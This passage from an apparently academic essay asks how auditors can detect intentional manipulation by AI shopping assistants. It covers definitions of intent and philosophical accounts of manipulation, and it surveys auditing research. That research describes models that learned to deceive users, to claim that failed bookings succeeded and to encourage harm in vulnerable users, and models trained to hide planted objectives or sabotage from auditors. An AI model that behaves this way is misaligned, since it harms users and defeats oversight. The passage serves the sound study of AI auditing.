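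The condition about aiming is the difficult one. Ashton accepts either an explicit aim or an implicit one, which exists whenever the agent had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. He argues that courts do the same when they infer a purpose from someone firing a loaded gun at another person's head. Read literally, though, this test covers too much. A patient who has a tooth pulled could have stayed at home and expected less pain that day, so under this test she directly intends the pain. Ashton himself says that she intends it only *obliquely*, as a known side effect. The later summary by Carroll and colleagues, including Ashton, replaces the aim with a benefit to the system. That excludes the pain, but it requires knowing what benefits the system.

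Ashton's main addition is oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it is almost certain that the effect will follow from its action or from the result it wants. For example, if someone blows up a plane for the insurance money, the passengers' deaths bring him nothing, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account he does not intend them. The law, however, can treat them as intended. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds oblique intent to the counterfactual definitions without requiring the agent's utility function.

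Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the counterfactual approach. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. In symbols, the main condition is

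$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi}}]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, π̂ is an alternative policy, and U is utility. The subscript on the right means that the outcomes Y keep the values they would have under π. As before, Y must contain no unnecessary outcomes.

Ward and colleagues refine Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to handle outcomes that the agent cannot influence. They imagine a recommender that is rewarded for watch time and whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. If the user falling asleep is the best outcome for the recommender, the original definition implies that it intends the sleeping user's watch time and not the waking user's. This is backwards, because the recommender can influence only the waking user's watch time. The refined definition therefore holds outcomes fixed only in circumstances where the agent's choice makes a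 difference. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility, which is the same path that an instrumental control incentive requires.

Their second definition does not use the utility function. An agent *behaviourally* intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes how the agent acts. The two definitions agree for an agent that always finds the best policy when its environment changes, and that abandons a policy as soon as another is equally good.

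| Definition | Actions | World model | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | A reference set of alternatives | The agent's probabilities over causal models | Needed |
| Ashton, direct intent | At least one alternative | The agent's own estimate of what its actions cause | Not needed if the aim is implicit |
| Ward and colleagues, first definition | A reference set of alternative policies | The agent's causal model | Needed |
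| Ward and colleagues, behavioural definition | What the agent does before and after a change | A causal model that fits both the world and the agent | Not needed |

The requirements in the second column are hard to apply to a language model, which has no explicit world model that a person could read. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to the first two definitions. The behavioural definition reduces the problem, but an observer still has to describe the situation using the features that affect the system's behaviour.

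### The grinder message under the definitions

In the invented example, the assistant prefers the urgent message, which is worth 0.40, to the plain one, which is worth 0.30. Now suppose that the shopper will buy with probability 0.45 whichever message she reads. The plain message is then worth 0.45, while the urgent one is still worth 0.40 because of the charge. A system that used urgency to influence the shopper will switch to the plain message, but one that merely copies sales talk will keep writing "decide today", because it never wrote that line to make a sale.

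The behavioural definition identifies intent by this switch. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and Ward and colleagues' first definition give the same result, because the urgent message is better than the plain one only until the sale is assured. Under Ashton's definition, the first system intends the sale as soon as it estimates that the urgent message makes one more likely, while the copier makes no such estimate. Without the small charge, the two messages would be equally good once the sale was assured, so a system that had used urgency deliberately might keep using it, and the behavioural test would miss its intent.

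Guaranteeing different outcomes can distinguish aims that look the same in ordinary conversations. A third assistant might seek hurry as an end in itself, because hurry and sales went together in its training. If the sale is assured, the seller stops pressing, but the hurry-seeker and the copier continue. If the shopper is already rushing for a train, and the message could not make her any more hurried, the seller and the hurry-seeker both stop and only the copier continues.

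Researchers have seen something like the hurry-seeker in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. Agents trained on this layout learned to run to the end of the level and ignored a coin placed in front of them. Ward and colleagues infer that these agents did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for their behavior. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them.

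Intent in this sense is a counterfactual claim about what a system would do if the outcome it might be seeking were already certain. A transcript alone can't settle that claim. Testing it requires changing the circumstances or predicting the result from the system's workings, and an outside auditor may not be able to do either. The system also has to detect the change. An assistant still in training could learn from new sales figures, but one with fixed weights can respond only to its input, such as a shopper's remark that she has already decided.

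Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, for intent by adding sentences to its prompts. When told to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another test, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical attention.

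In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. That inference is unreliable because the added sentence did more than establish that he already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted its balance between being helpful and being harmless. Adding "I've already decided to buy" has the same defect, because it might also make the shopper sound confident or impatient. The tests were demonstrations on a few prompts, and the researchers themselves judged whether the answers differed in meaning.

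### Falsehood, indifference and imitation

The definitions can establish that an assistant intends to influence someone, but not that the influence is manipulative. The calculation is the same whether or not the store really has two grinders left. An assistant that explained a longer warranty instead, at the same cost and with the same success, would intend the sale in the same way.

Looking for an intention to mislead doesn't help much. On Noggle's definition, a manipulator tries to give the target a faulty belief or emotion. The assistant intends the shopper to believe that stock is low, because that belief sells grinders, but the message would sell just as many if the belief were true. On the counterfactual definitions, the belief's falsity is therefore a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. If Noggle's definition requires the manipulator to aim at the fault itself, an assistant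 that aims only at sales would hardly ever meet it, however many false counts it gave. Ashton's oblique intent would cover the falsity if the assistant was almost certain the count was wrong.

Klenk's indifference is easier to express in these terms. The test is whether the message changes when the real stock changes from two to two hundred. Everitt and colleagues call the matching concept a *response incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a variable. If the assistant earns reward only for sales and shoppers can't see into the warehouse, it has no response incentive on the true count. A fine for false counts would create one. This test is close to Klenk's counterfactual test and doesn't require deciding what the assistant was aiming at.

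The copier in the example was easy to identify because its imitation was crude. Real salesmen stop pressing once the customer has agreed to buy, and a model that imitates them well will stop too. Such a model intends the sale under the behavioural definition. An interpretationist can accept this, while others will reply that the intention belonged to the salesmen. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition could attribute intent to a very broad range of systems. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models act on a causal model in the robustly optimal way their theory assumes.

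The verdict also depends on what counts as part of the system. A banner that shows "Only two left" to every visitor doesn't react to anything. But suppose A/B testing software chose the banner by counting sales and subtracting the charge for urgency. If the software ran the test again on shoppers who were equally likely to buy with either message, it would choose the plain one. The banner therefore satisfies the behavioural definition only when the software is counted as part of the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots that applies Ashton's definitions, proposes that a system can also have an intention through its designer's intention, but concedes that this is more complicated when the system acts autonomously. An auditor could find an intent to sell in the store, the A/B testing software or both, but would still have to show that the banner sells by manipulation.

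## What an auditor can learn about a system's aims

To find out whether an assistant intends a sale, someone has to see what it does when the sale is already certain. The consumer-protection official with a folder of screenshots can't arrange that. If he works under a rule against intentional manipulation, he may well wonder whether the rule gives him anything to apply. The argument that it doesn't is short:

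1. An auditor can use a standard only if she can get evidence about whether a system meets it.
2. An auditor who cannot see a system's goals has no evidence about what it intends.
3. So a standard that turns on intent is empty for that auditor.

"Empty" could mean three things here. There may be no fact about what the system intends. There may be a fact, but no evidence of it that the auditor can observe. Or she may observe evidence that is too weak to support a finding against anyone.

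If there is no fact about what a system intended, more access would not help the auditor. Even the developer, who has every weight and log, could not say what the system intended. In that case, lawmakers should stop using the word "intent". Counterfactual definitions of intent do at least supply a fact, since the assistant either would or would not stop writing "decide today" once the shopper had agreed to buy. Someone may object that this isn't real intent, but that is a disagreement about what the law should mean by the word.

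An auditor who can't see a system's goals may still have evidence about them, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without seeing the virus. But the rash is evidence only because measles makes it more likely than other illnesses do. If every possible aim predicted the same behaviour equally well, the auditor would learn nothing about the system's aims by watching the behaviour, and there is a proof that something close to this is true.

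### One pattern of behaviour, many aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider software that tries to work out what people want by watching them. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. A planner p turns R into a policy π, which fixes what the agent does in each situation, so the planner contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if p(R) = π.

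Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any aim. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

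Suppose the grinder assistant presses shoppers who hesitate and stops once they agree to buy. Several explanations fit this behavior. The assistant may aim to make sales and be good at it. It may aim to prevent sales but be so bad at it that it always picks the message most likely to produce one. Its only aim may be to write exactly these words in exactly these situations. Or it may behave this way without having any preferences.

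Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't settle which explanation is right, though most people would discard the hopeless saboteur and choose the simplest explanation that remained. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing "wants sales and picks the best message" into "wants no sales and picks the worst message" takes little more than two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Explanations with no real aim are simpler still, because they need only a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person is more complex, because it also has to specify which biases she has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their argument for the greater complexity of realistic accounts is mostly qualitative, and their results hold only for programming languages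 they consider reasonable.

The theorem limits an auditor less than it seems to. Armstrong and Mindermann want to recover the whole reward function so that a machine can act on it, but an auditor looking for manipulation needs much less. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, she needs to know whether the assistant would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed. That is a fact about its policy, which the theorem allows an observer to know completely. The theorem still holds, but the definition treats the hopeless saboteur as intending sales because it acts exactly as a good seller would. A shopper would have little reason to object to that. The theorem is a bigger problem for definitions that require the system's utility function, because the auditor would have to infer that function from behaviour.

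Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring aims from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An auditor often has grounds for such an assumption. If she knows that a store trained its assistant on sales figures and that sales then rose, she has good reason to doubt that the assistant is trying to reduce sales and failing. The official with the screenshots has weaker grounds, knowing only that stores generally want to sell things.

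### How far the comparison with courts goes

Courts infer that people acted intentionally without observing their intentions directly, as in Ashton's example of the loaded gun. If unseen goals left no evidence, much of the criminal law would be unenforceable, as would the rule against intentional manipulation.

An auditor who can't see a system's goals still has some evidence about them, but inferring goals may be less reliable for a machine than for a person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, given their theorem, people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation in order to judge one another's preferences. A juror, for example, assumes that a defendant likes money, fears pain and knows what guns do. These assumptions vary even among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically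 different ways.

Some of the juror's assumptions fail for a language model. A person who flatters a customer, mentions a deadline and then flatters her again probably wants something. A language model can produce the same sequence because it was common in the sales talk it learned from. People also keep roughly the same aims from day to day, whereas changing the system prompt can switch a model from writing for a store to writing for a consumer magazine. An auditor who reads a transcript like a juror is likely to see too much purpose in it.

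In another respect, an auditor can be better placed than a court. A court can't rerun an arson case without the insurance policy to see whether the defendant would still set the fire. An auditor with query access can run this kind of test on an assistant, removing a suspected motive and repeating the situation two hundred times in an afternoon. An auditor who has only transcripts is more like a court, because both work from records of past conduct, but she can't draw on knowledge of human nature as a court does, and she can't run experiments.

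### An assistant that says only true things

Suppose the store sells its own brand of grinder alongside a rival's and makes more money on its own. The store's grinder has the longer warranty, and the rival's is quieter. A shopper asks which to buy, and the assistant recommends the store's grinder, citing its warranty, and everything it writes is true.

An honest adviser who thought that warranties matter most could have written exactly the same reply. On Noggle's definition, the assistant manipulates if it is trying to give the warranty more weight than it thinks the warranty deserves, while the adviser does not manipulate. Nothing in the transcript distinguishes the two, and neither a fact-checker nor a list of pressure tactics would flag either reply.

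More conversations can distinguish an adviser who cares about warranties from an assistant that serves the store, if the auditor chooses the conditions. She could look for a pair of products where the rival's has the longer warranty and the store's is quieter. The adviser now recommends the rival's product, while the assistant still recommends the store's and starts praising its quiet motor. Each of the assistant's replies is true and sounds reasonable, but its reasons change from one reply to the next while it keeps recommending the store's product.

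The auditor would then know that the assistant favours the store's brand, but not why. The assistant might have learned from marketing copy that the brand is excellent, like the salesman who believed his leaflet. It would help to test it with a rival product that is better in every respect. An assistant that merely had a high opinion of the brand should then concede that the rival is better. If it still steers the shopper towards the store's product, or changes the subject, it is much harder to believe that the reasons it gives play any part in its choice. That is close to what Klenk means by indifference.

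Language models can learn to mislead by omission. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs up or thumbs down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rated the chatbot more highly if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In another setting, it learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Judge models that could recognise open encouragement of violence or drug use often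 missed these subtler behaviours.

### Reading transcripts

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tests whether a language model can identify ill-intentioned assistants from what they write. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played both assistants and users in eight kinds of decision, from what to eat for lunch to whether to report misconduct at work. Just under a fifth of the assistants had instructions to lead users to decisions that contradicted the users' own goals. The detector used intent-aware prompting, in which a model first summarises each speaker's apparent intentions and then uses the summaries to judge whether the conversation is manipulative.

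The detector gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, with 2 as the cutoff. The table shows total counts across all eight kinds of decision. Its last row is calculated by applying the same error rates to a population in which only one assistant in a hundred is malicious.

| | Yes or no | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious assistants missed | 73% | 20% |
| Benign assistants wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 2.0% |
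| Flags that were correct in the experiment | 96% | 90% |
| Flags that would be correct if 1 in 100 were malicious | 54% | 29% |

Pi and colleagues claim zero false positives in their abstract, but the yes-or-no detector wrongly flagged 15 of 6,520 benign cases, which is still very few. However, it missed nearly three-quarters of the malicious assistants. The score missed far fewer but wrongly flagged many more benign ones. For conversations about ethical dilemmas, more than a quarter of the assistants it flagged were benign. Pi and colleagues report the score's results at the cutoff that worked best on these conversations, so it may do worse on new ones.

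The detector probably wasn't recognising intent itself. The yes-or-no version did best on financial decisions, where it caught about half of the malicious assistants. Pi and colleagues suggest that these conversations contained clearer signs, such as misleading investment claims and pressure. If so, the detector was inferring the aim from manipulative cues, and it would find few such cues in an assistant that says only true things. Assistants that planned their approach in advance received lower manipulation scores than those that didn't, yet they were more successful. In the longer conversations, simulated users accepted 36% of their recommendations, compared with 6% for assistants that hadn't planned. Detection was also easier in the experiment than in the grinder case in one way, because the malicious assistants were working against goals that the users had just stated, whereas a shopper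 who asks which grinder to buy has stated no such goal.

The official's screenshots contain some evidence about intent, but if malicious assistants are rare, most flags from a sensitive detector will be wrong. A flag may justify opening an investigation, but hardly a finding against the store. Comparing the screenshots helps only a little, because they come from people who complained and can't show how often the assistant left other shoppers alone.

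### Changing one thing at a time

With query access, an auditor can run comparisons like the one with the warranties. Li (2026) did so in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol advised on 25 invented choices between two options, each better in one of two respects that the user said mattered equally. Li gave the model a private objective to promote one option, with permission to use concealment, invented drawbacks and false urgency, then made the other option the target and repeated the test. Each reply scored +1 if it recommended the target, −1 if it recommended the other option and 0 if it made no overall choice. A model that favored one option regardless of the target would average zero, since that option was the target only half the time.

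One version of the system passed the objective through three model calls. The first turned it into a motivation, the second rewrote the motivation to remove deception and pressure, and the third answered the user without seeing the original objective. One user was choosing between two language courses. Course M had three more live sessions, while Course K, the target, had six more practice drills. The reply recommended Course K for the drills and mentioned that it had fewer live sessions, so it looks like honest advice when read alone.

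Across 250 replies, Li's system recommended the target 65 times, recommended the other option 16 times, and made no choice in the remaining 169, for an average score of 0.196. A single transcript is weak evidence of this tendency, because in any one reply Li's system is only about 1.6 times as likely to recommend the target as an even-handed system that makes a choice equally often. But the even-handed system would be very unlikely to produce a split of 65 to 16.

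Li also gave the raw objective to a single call of the model, which had to pursue it while answering the user. This time the model recommended the target 37 times and the other option 76 times. Li suggests that the model may have recognised the manipulative motive and steered against it, but did not test that explanation. An auditor who had only the store's instructions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the assistant's advice.

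The experiment tested one model on a small set of artificial choices, and whoever coded the replies may have known the target. An outside auditor also can't reverse a store's hidden objective as Li could. The auditor can change only what the assistant sees, such as which product carries the store's name, and infer the target from how the advice changes.

An auditor also has to test the assistant with users it is likely to manipulate. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot on simulated users, only 2% of whom would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers tested it with two users who differed only in character traits, it treated them differently. An auditor who sampled 50 users at random from such a population would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible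 users. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language could not distinguish the trained chatbot from the original.

This is good evidence that the chatbot responded to vulnerability. The evidence that it *intended* to win approval is weaker, because a learned habit of encouraging people with certain traits would produce the same difference between the two users. The researchers varied the user, but to distinguish intent from habit they would have had to vary whether approval was already certain. The difference between the two users does give an auditor most of what they need to apply Klenk's criterion, or to answer Barnhill's question about whether an influence plays on a weakness.

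An outsider's main difficulty is guessing which traits to vary. Williams and colleagues point out that only the people who trained a system can check it on the kinds of conversation it was trained on. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a partial solution. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely disclosed, and used an automated investigator to look for them. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.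 A shopper's chat window doesn't usually allow this, so an auditor would need more flexible query access.

Results from automated audits also depend heavily on how the auditor sets them up. In Petri, a widely used tool, one model invents a scenario to provoke a target model, and another grades what the target does. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave the model that invents scenarios different background material while leaving the targets unchanged. Records of the target's earlier behaviour raised the average score for cheating on impossible coding tasks from 1.7 to 6.1 (on a scale from 1 to 10) in one pairing of models, and a real codebase lowered it from 4.8 to 1.3 in another. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy. An auditor can still use one fixed set-up to compare how an assistant treats hurried and patient shoppers, but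 she should be wary of reporting that it "manipulates 20% of the time".

The codebase results also complicate the worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. In the two pairings where the codebase reduced cheating, graders also rated the scenarios as more realistic. If the targets had been behaving better because the tests were obvious, cheating should have increased as the scenarios became more realistic. Slater and colleagues suggest that a fixed codebase may have reduced cheating by limiting the inventing model's freedom to set up temptations. The graders found little sign of test recognition under any condition, so the result doesn't show that it is harmless.

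### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which internal access reveals an aim that behaviour does not. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting so confidently that he may hold a better one. She calls. She may want his money and have called because her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot and have called because his manner suggested that he would. The two aims are exact opposites here, yet they produce the same move. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A language model's weights don't come with names, so an investigator has to interpret them.

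Researchers test how well auditing works by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which four teams with different access to a model searched for an objective it had learned to conceal. Three teams found it. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

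Some tools point quite directly to planted objectives. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the scores models give to possible next words. The researchers applied it to an auditing game in which the hidden objectives concerned supposed quirks of the software that grades a model's answers in training. One supposed quirk was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate was completely inappropriate, and "chocolate" stood out among the words the method returned. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) is closer to the example of the store's assistant, because one of its planted objectives was to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. The researchers found internal features that were most active in passages recommending the brand. Suppressing the features for the three planted objectives removed the planted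 behaviour entirely in both models tested.

That experiment shows that the features cause the promotion, which a transcript couldn't show. It doesn't show that the model aims to sell mousse, because the features could equally belong to a habit. An auditor would still have to check whether the recommendations stop once the customer has decided to buy. The researchers also found the features by comparing conversations that brought out the promotion with conversations that didn't, so they already knew which behavior to look for.

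In *AuditBench*, tools that examine a model's internals gave the investigator limited help. With chat alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool overall, which had the target continue many different pieces of raw text and needed no access to its internals, raised this to 58.0%. On the models that were easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools made the investigator slightly less successful than chat alone. One reason is that the investigator has to interpret what the tools show and can fail to do so. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the tests. An internal tool showed features related to programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

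These success rates are also generous by a regulator's standards. The investigator succeeded if any of ten guesses about a model was right, whereas a regulator could not credibly accuse a store of ten different aims. The investigator also knew that there was something to find, so the rates don't measure how often it would accuse an innocent model. The same is true of the result in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes an automated agent that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include innocent models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But two benign models are too few to estimate a rate of false accusations, and the saboteurs had not been trained to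 hide what they did.

Planted objectives may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, while a tendency that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. In that case, an auditor might learn more from the store's training records than from the weights. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, an auditor who read the records would have learned that the chatbot was rewarded for users' approval and so had an incentive to please them. The auditor would also have found the conversations with susceptible users, and so would have known whom to impersonate.

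### Asking the system for its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor with access to it may hope to find the model's aim stated there. Williams and colleagues gave their therapy chatbot a private scratchpad and compared what it wrote about susceptible and independent versions of the same user. Before encouraging something harmful, the chatbot nearly always justified doing so as good for the user. Quite often it also proposed to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful motive without that justification.

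If the scratchpad recorded how the chatbot reached its answers, these passages would be evidence of intent in Ward and colleagues' sense. Williams and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because earlier studies had found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process behind its answer. Their results give another reason for caution. Although the chatbot had not used the scratchpad during training, its reasoning had shifted to justify whatever the training rewarded, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. So an auditor shouldn't clear an assistant just because its reasoning expresses concern for the shopper.

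A stated plan to deceive seems more telling than a denial, but what a model admits depends heavily on how people have trained or adjusted it. The models in *AuditBench* often confessed to their hidden behaviours when asked. Further training taught them not to confess, but the behaviours remained. Sheshadri and colleagues also adjusted the models' internal activations to try to make them more honest. The adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3% as it followed up the false leads.

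In Li's three-call system, even perfectly faithful reasoning would not have revealed the objective. The call that answered the user received a rewritten intention favouring Course K, but not the original instructions or the source of the preference. An auditor could read everything that call wrote and find only a case for more practice drills, with no sign that someone had told the system to promote the course.

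## Definitions that rest on bypassing reason, and tests for manipulative techniques

An auditor who can't determine an assistant's aims can still examine how its messages influence people. A process-based criterion seems well suited to this, because a false stock count is false whatever the assistant intended. Such criteria usually define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. Philosophers have defined this bypassing in several ways, and some of their definitions still depend on the influencer's intention.

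### Versions of "bypassing reason"

On the most literal version of this definition, a manipulator changes what someone does without engaging her reasoning at all. This covers subliminal messages but not guilt trips. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) takes examples from the debate about free will, such as a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder. A shopping assistant's messages don't work this way, because the shopper has to read them and draw a conclusion.

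Gorin's counterexample is a presidential candidate who quotes Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives, although he is very sceptical that God exists. Voters conclude that he is like them and take this as a reason to vote for him. The candidate needs them to draw that inference, and he would not quote Scripture if he thought they couldn't. He seems to manipulate them, but he does it through their own reasoning.

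Hidden influence is a less demanding idea. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert in their sense if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The A/B-tested grinder message qualifies, since the shopper can read it but can't see that software chose it because it makes people hurry.

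This version also excludes guilt trips, because they are usually as open as nagging, but it is still useful to an auditor. Although she can't tell from a transcript what the shopper noticed, she can check whether the shopper could easily have found out, for instance because the store publishes its stock levels or labels the products it earns most from.

Showing that an influence was hidden doesn't establish that it harmed the target's autonomy, the harm Susser and colleagues consider deepest. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Anyone who claims that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy therefore has to test that claim empirically.

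The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." One way to develop this idea is to define manipulation as introducing non-rational influences into someone's thinking. Guilt trips then count as manipulation whether or not they are hidden, but so do gruesome pictures of diseased lungs, even when the smoker who sees them already knows the risks. Most people think such warnings are fair. One could reply that emotions can be rational too, so a warning that arouses fitting fear doesn't manipulate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we must still ask which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

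On the most recent versions, manipulation interferes with how people respond to reasons. On Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, the manipulator uses the target's ability to reason against her, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This account handles the smoker case well, since the picture may help him give a known danger the weight it deserves. It also covers Gorin's case of a 90-year-old patient who insists on a treatment her doctor considers futile. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she becomes frightened and declines. The doctor hasn't lied, but he has exploited a known flaw in how people weigh such figures. An AI assistant could do the same by reporting that one in ten customers returns a rival's grinder.

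It is hard to say which reasons matter in these definitions. Suppose an assistant accurately describes an expensive grinder to a shopper who really wants one but is deep in debt, and this persuades her to buy it. An auditor who defines reasons by the shopper's own goals will see nothing wrong, but one who defines them by what is objectively good for her may object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other senses of "reason" and notes that we can't properly evaluate these definitions until their defenders choose one.

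### The intention inside the definition

Some definitions based on responding to reasons also require intention. Renzo's manipulator is "intentionally interfering" with the target's efforts. In 2015, Jason Hanna required the "intentional use" of non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. In 2018, Gorin described manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons." An auditor who applied any of these as written would have to prove intention as well as technique, and intention is difficult to prove for a machine. Neither Raz's sentence nor the definition in the abstract of *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* mentions intention, though the latter involves targeting a weakness, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that by accident.

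Without the word "intentionally", Renzo's definition would also cover loud music in a shop and a badly translated manual, since both interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Pepp and colleagues replace the aim with a requirement that the influence occur partly because of its power to sway people. That requirement would also exclude the manual, but an auditor would usually need the store's test records to apply it.

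Removing "deliberately" weakens Gorin's definition less. A process fails to track reasons if it would produce the same message whether or not the reason given in the message were true. This is close to the test for Klenk's indifference. An auditor can run the test by picking products whose stock she can verify and checking whether "Only two left" also appears beside fully stocked ones. The test also catches some innocent things, such as a sale sign that a clerk forgot to remove. Few people would call the sign manipulative, although a consumer-protection official might reasonably tell the shop to take it down.

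Without the word, however, the definition no longer covers everything Gorin wants it to. He thinks people can manipulate with good reasons and sound arguments. One of his candidates, much like Klenk's politician, wins office with good arguments for the right policies, which she adopted only because they were popular. An auditor would find nothing false or unfair in her speeches. The way she chose her platform fails to track reasons, but an auditor could discover this only by learning how she would have argued if the polls had been different.

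### From a definition to a list of techniques

Few auditors apply definitions like these directly to transcripts. It is easier to list manipulative cues, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt, and measure a system's propensity by counting how often it uses them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) provides some of the groundwork by examining the mechanisms through which AI systems persuade people and the model features that make those mechanisms available. It also notes that AI persuasion can benefit people as well as harm them, so finding one of these mechanisms in a message does not by itself show that the developer did something wrong.

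The result of a test for manipulative techniques depends on which techniques its designers include. *DarkBench* (2025) is a standard set of prompts that tests language models for dark patterns, a term from interface design for tricks such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription. *DarkBench* acknowledges that its choice and definitions of the patterns may reflect its creators' biases, including assumptions about users that other people don't share. Philosophers have the same disagreement about what counts as manipulation, but a score can hide it. Two auditors with different lists of techniques can test the same assistant and report different amounts of manipulation, even if both count correctly.

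*DarkBench* also warns that someone could use its benchmark to train models to use more dark patterns. Auditors should also worry that a developer could train a model to avoid everything on a published list, and that the model might go on influencing people by means the list leaves out. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered their chatbots' training data. The chatbots lost their obvious faults but acquired subtler ones.

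### Scoring fifteen strategies

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a much more detailed list. They had 13 language models play an assistant in 1,000 scenarios, from emotional support to shopping. GPT-4o played the user, and each conversation lasted four turns. In one scenario, a price-conscious shopper can't decide between a new smartwatch and last year's discounted model. The researchers gave the assistant a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. In every turn, the assistant had to write a "thought" analysing how to reach the goal, and then a reply. The user saw only the reply.

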